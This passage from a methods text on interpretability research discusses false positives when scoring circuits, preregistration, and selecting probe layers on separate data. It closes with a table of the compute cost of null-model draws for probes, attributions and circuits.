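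The choice of statistic can determine which explanation ranks highest. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of altered circuits for the greater-than task. KL divergence ranked the worse circuit first in 4.4% of pairs under resampling and 53.4% under zero ablation. In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the worse circuit's share of valid answers was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. The study's three scores and three types of ablation make nine statistics. With nine independent tests at the 0.05 level, the probability of at least one false positive is 37%. Scores from the same circuit are related, so the real figure would be lower but could still be well above 5%.

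In their position paper, Méloux and colleagues suggest preregistration, recording the planned analysis before seeing the results. For a test against null explanations, the plan should include the statistic, the null, the layers or components, and the number of draws. The number of draws should be fixed in advance because a researcher who keeps adding them until p falls below 0.05 will get too many false positives.

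Kong and Li fixed the layer and token position before they evaluated their main set of prompts, so they did not need to correct for a search over layers. Their main analysis had six p-values, from two statistics in each of three models, and all six were well below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083.

When researchers have no good basis for choosing a layer, component or statistic in advance, they can choose it using one set of data and compute the score on another. Geng and colleagues used separate sets of prompts to find circuits, score them and test their behaviour, and another set to calculate average activations.

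When Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer for each style using the test questions, AUROC was 0.095 lower on average for the other three styles than for textbook prose. The drop grew to 0.160 when they picked one layer per model using only textbook questions. Someone who deploys a probe without examples of the new style would face the larger drop.

Choosing the layer on separate data prevents chance from inflating its test score, but some layers may be easier to probe even in an untrained network. If the null is a randomised network, the researcher must therefore also use the selection data to choose the best layer in each null network. If the null is shuffled labels, the researcher can keep the layer already chosen, provided that the probe is then trained and tested entirely on new data.

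### The cost of each null draw

| Null | Work for each draw |
|---|---|
| Attribution scores shuffled within layers | Recompute the correlation |
| Shuffled labels | Retrain the probes on stored activations |
| Random circuits | Run the ablated network on the prompts |
| Randomised networks, for probes | Extract new activations and retrain the probes |
| Randomised networks, for attributions | Recompute the scores and measure every effect again |
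| Randomised networks, for circuits | Repeat the discovery and score the result |

Extracting activations usually takes most of the compute in probing. Mishra and colleagues needed 4 to 6 hours per model on an A100 GPU to extract them, but only 1 to 2 hours on ordinary processors to train all their probes. At that rate, 19 randomised networks would take 76 to 114 GPU-hours per model, and the 239 needed for a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers would take roughly 1,000 to 1,400. With the maximum statistic, 19 networks are enough. It requires no extra runs of the network, because a single run produces the activations for every layer.

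Attributions take more compute because the intervention effects must be measured again on each null network. With 144 heads and 100 prompts, this takes 14,400 runs per network, or about 270,000 for 19 null networks. Circuits can require far more runs. According to the variance analysis by Méloux and colleagues, measuring every edge's effect exactly takes two runs per edge for each prompt. A network with 30,000 edges and 100 prompts would therefore need 6 million runs, and 19 null networks would need 114 million. Gradient-based approximations avoid most of this computation.

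Researchers can sometimes stop drawing null scores early. If they planned 19 draws and one null score matches or exceeds the observed score, p will be at least 0.10, so the remaining draws can't make the result significant at the 0.05 level.
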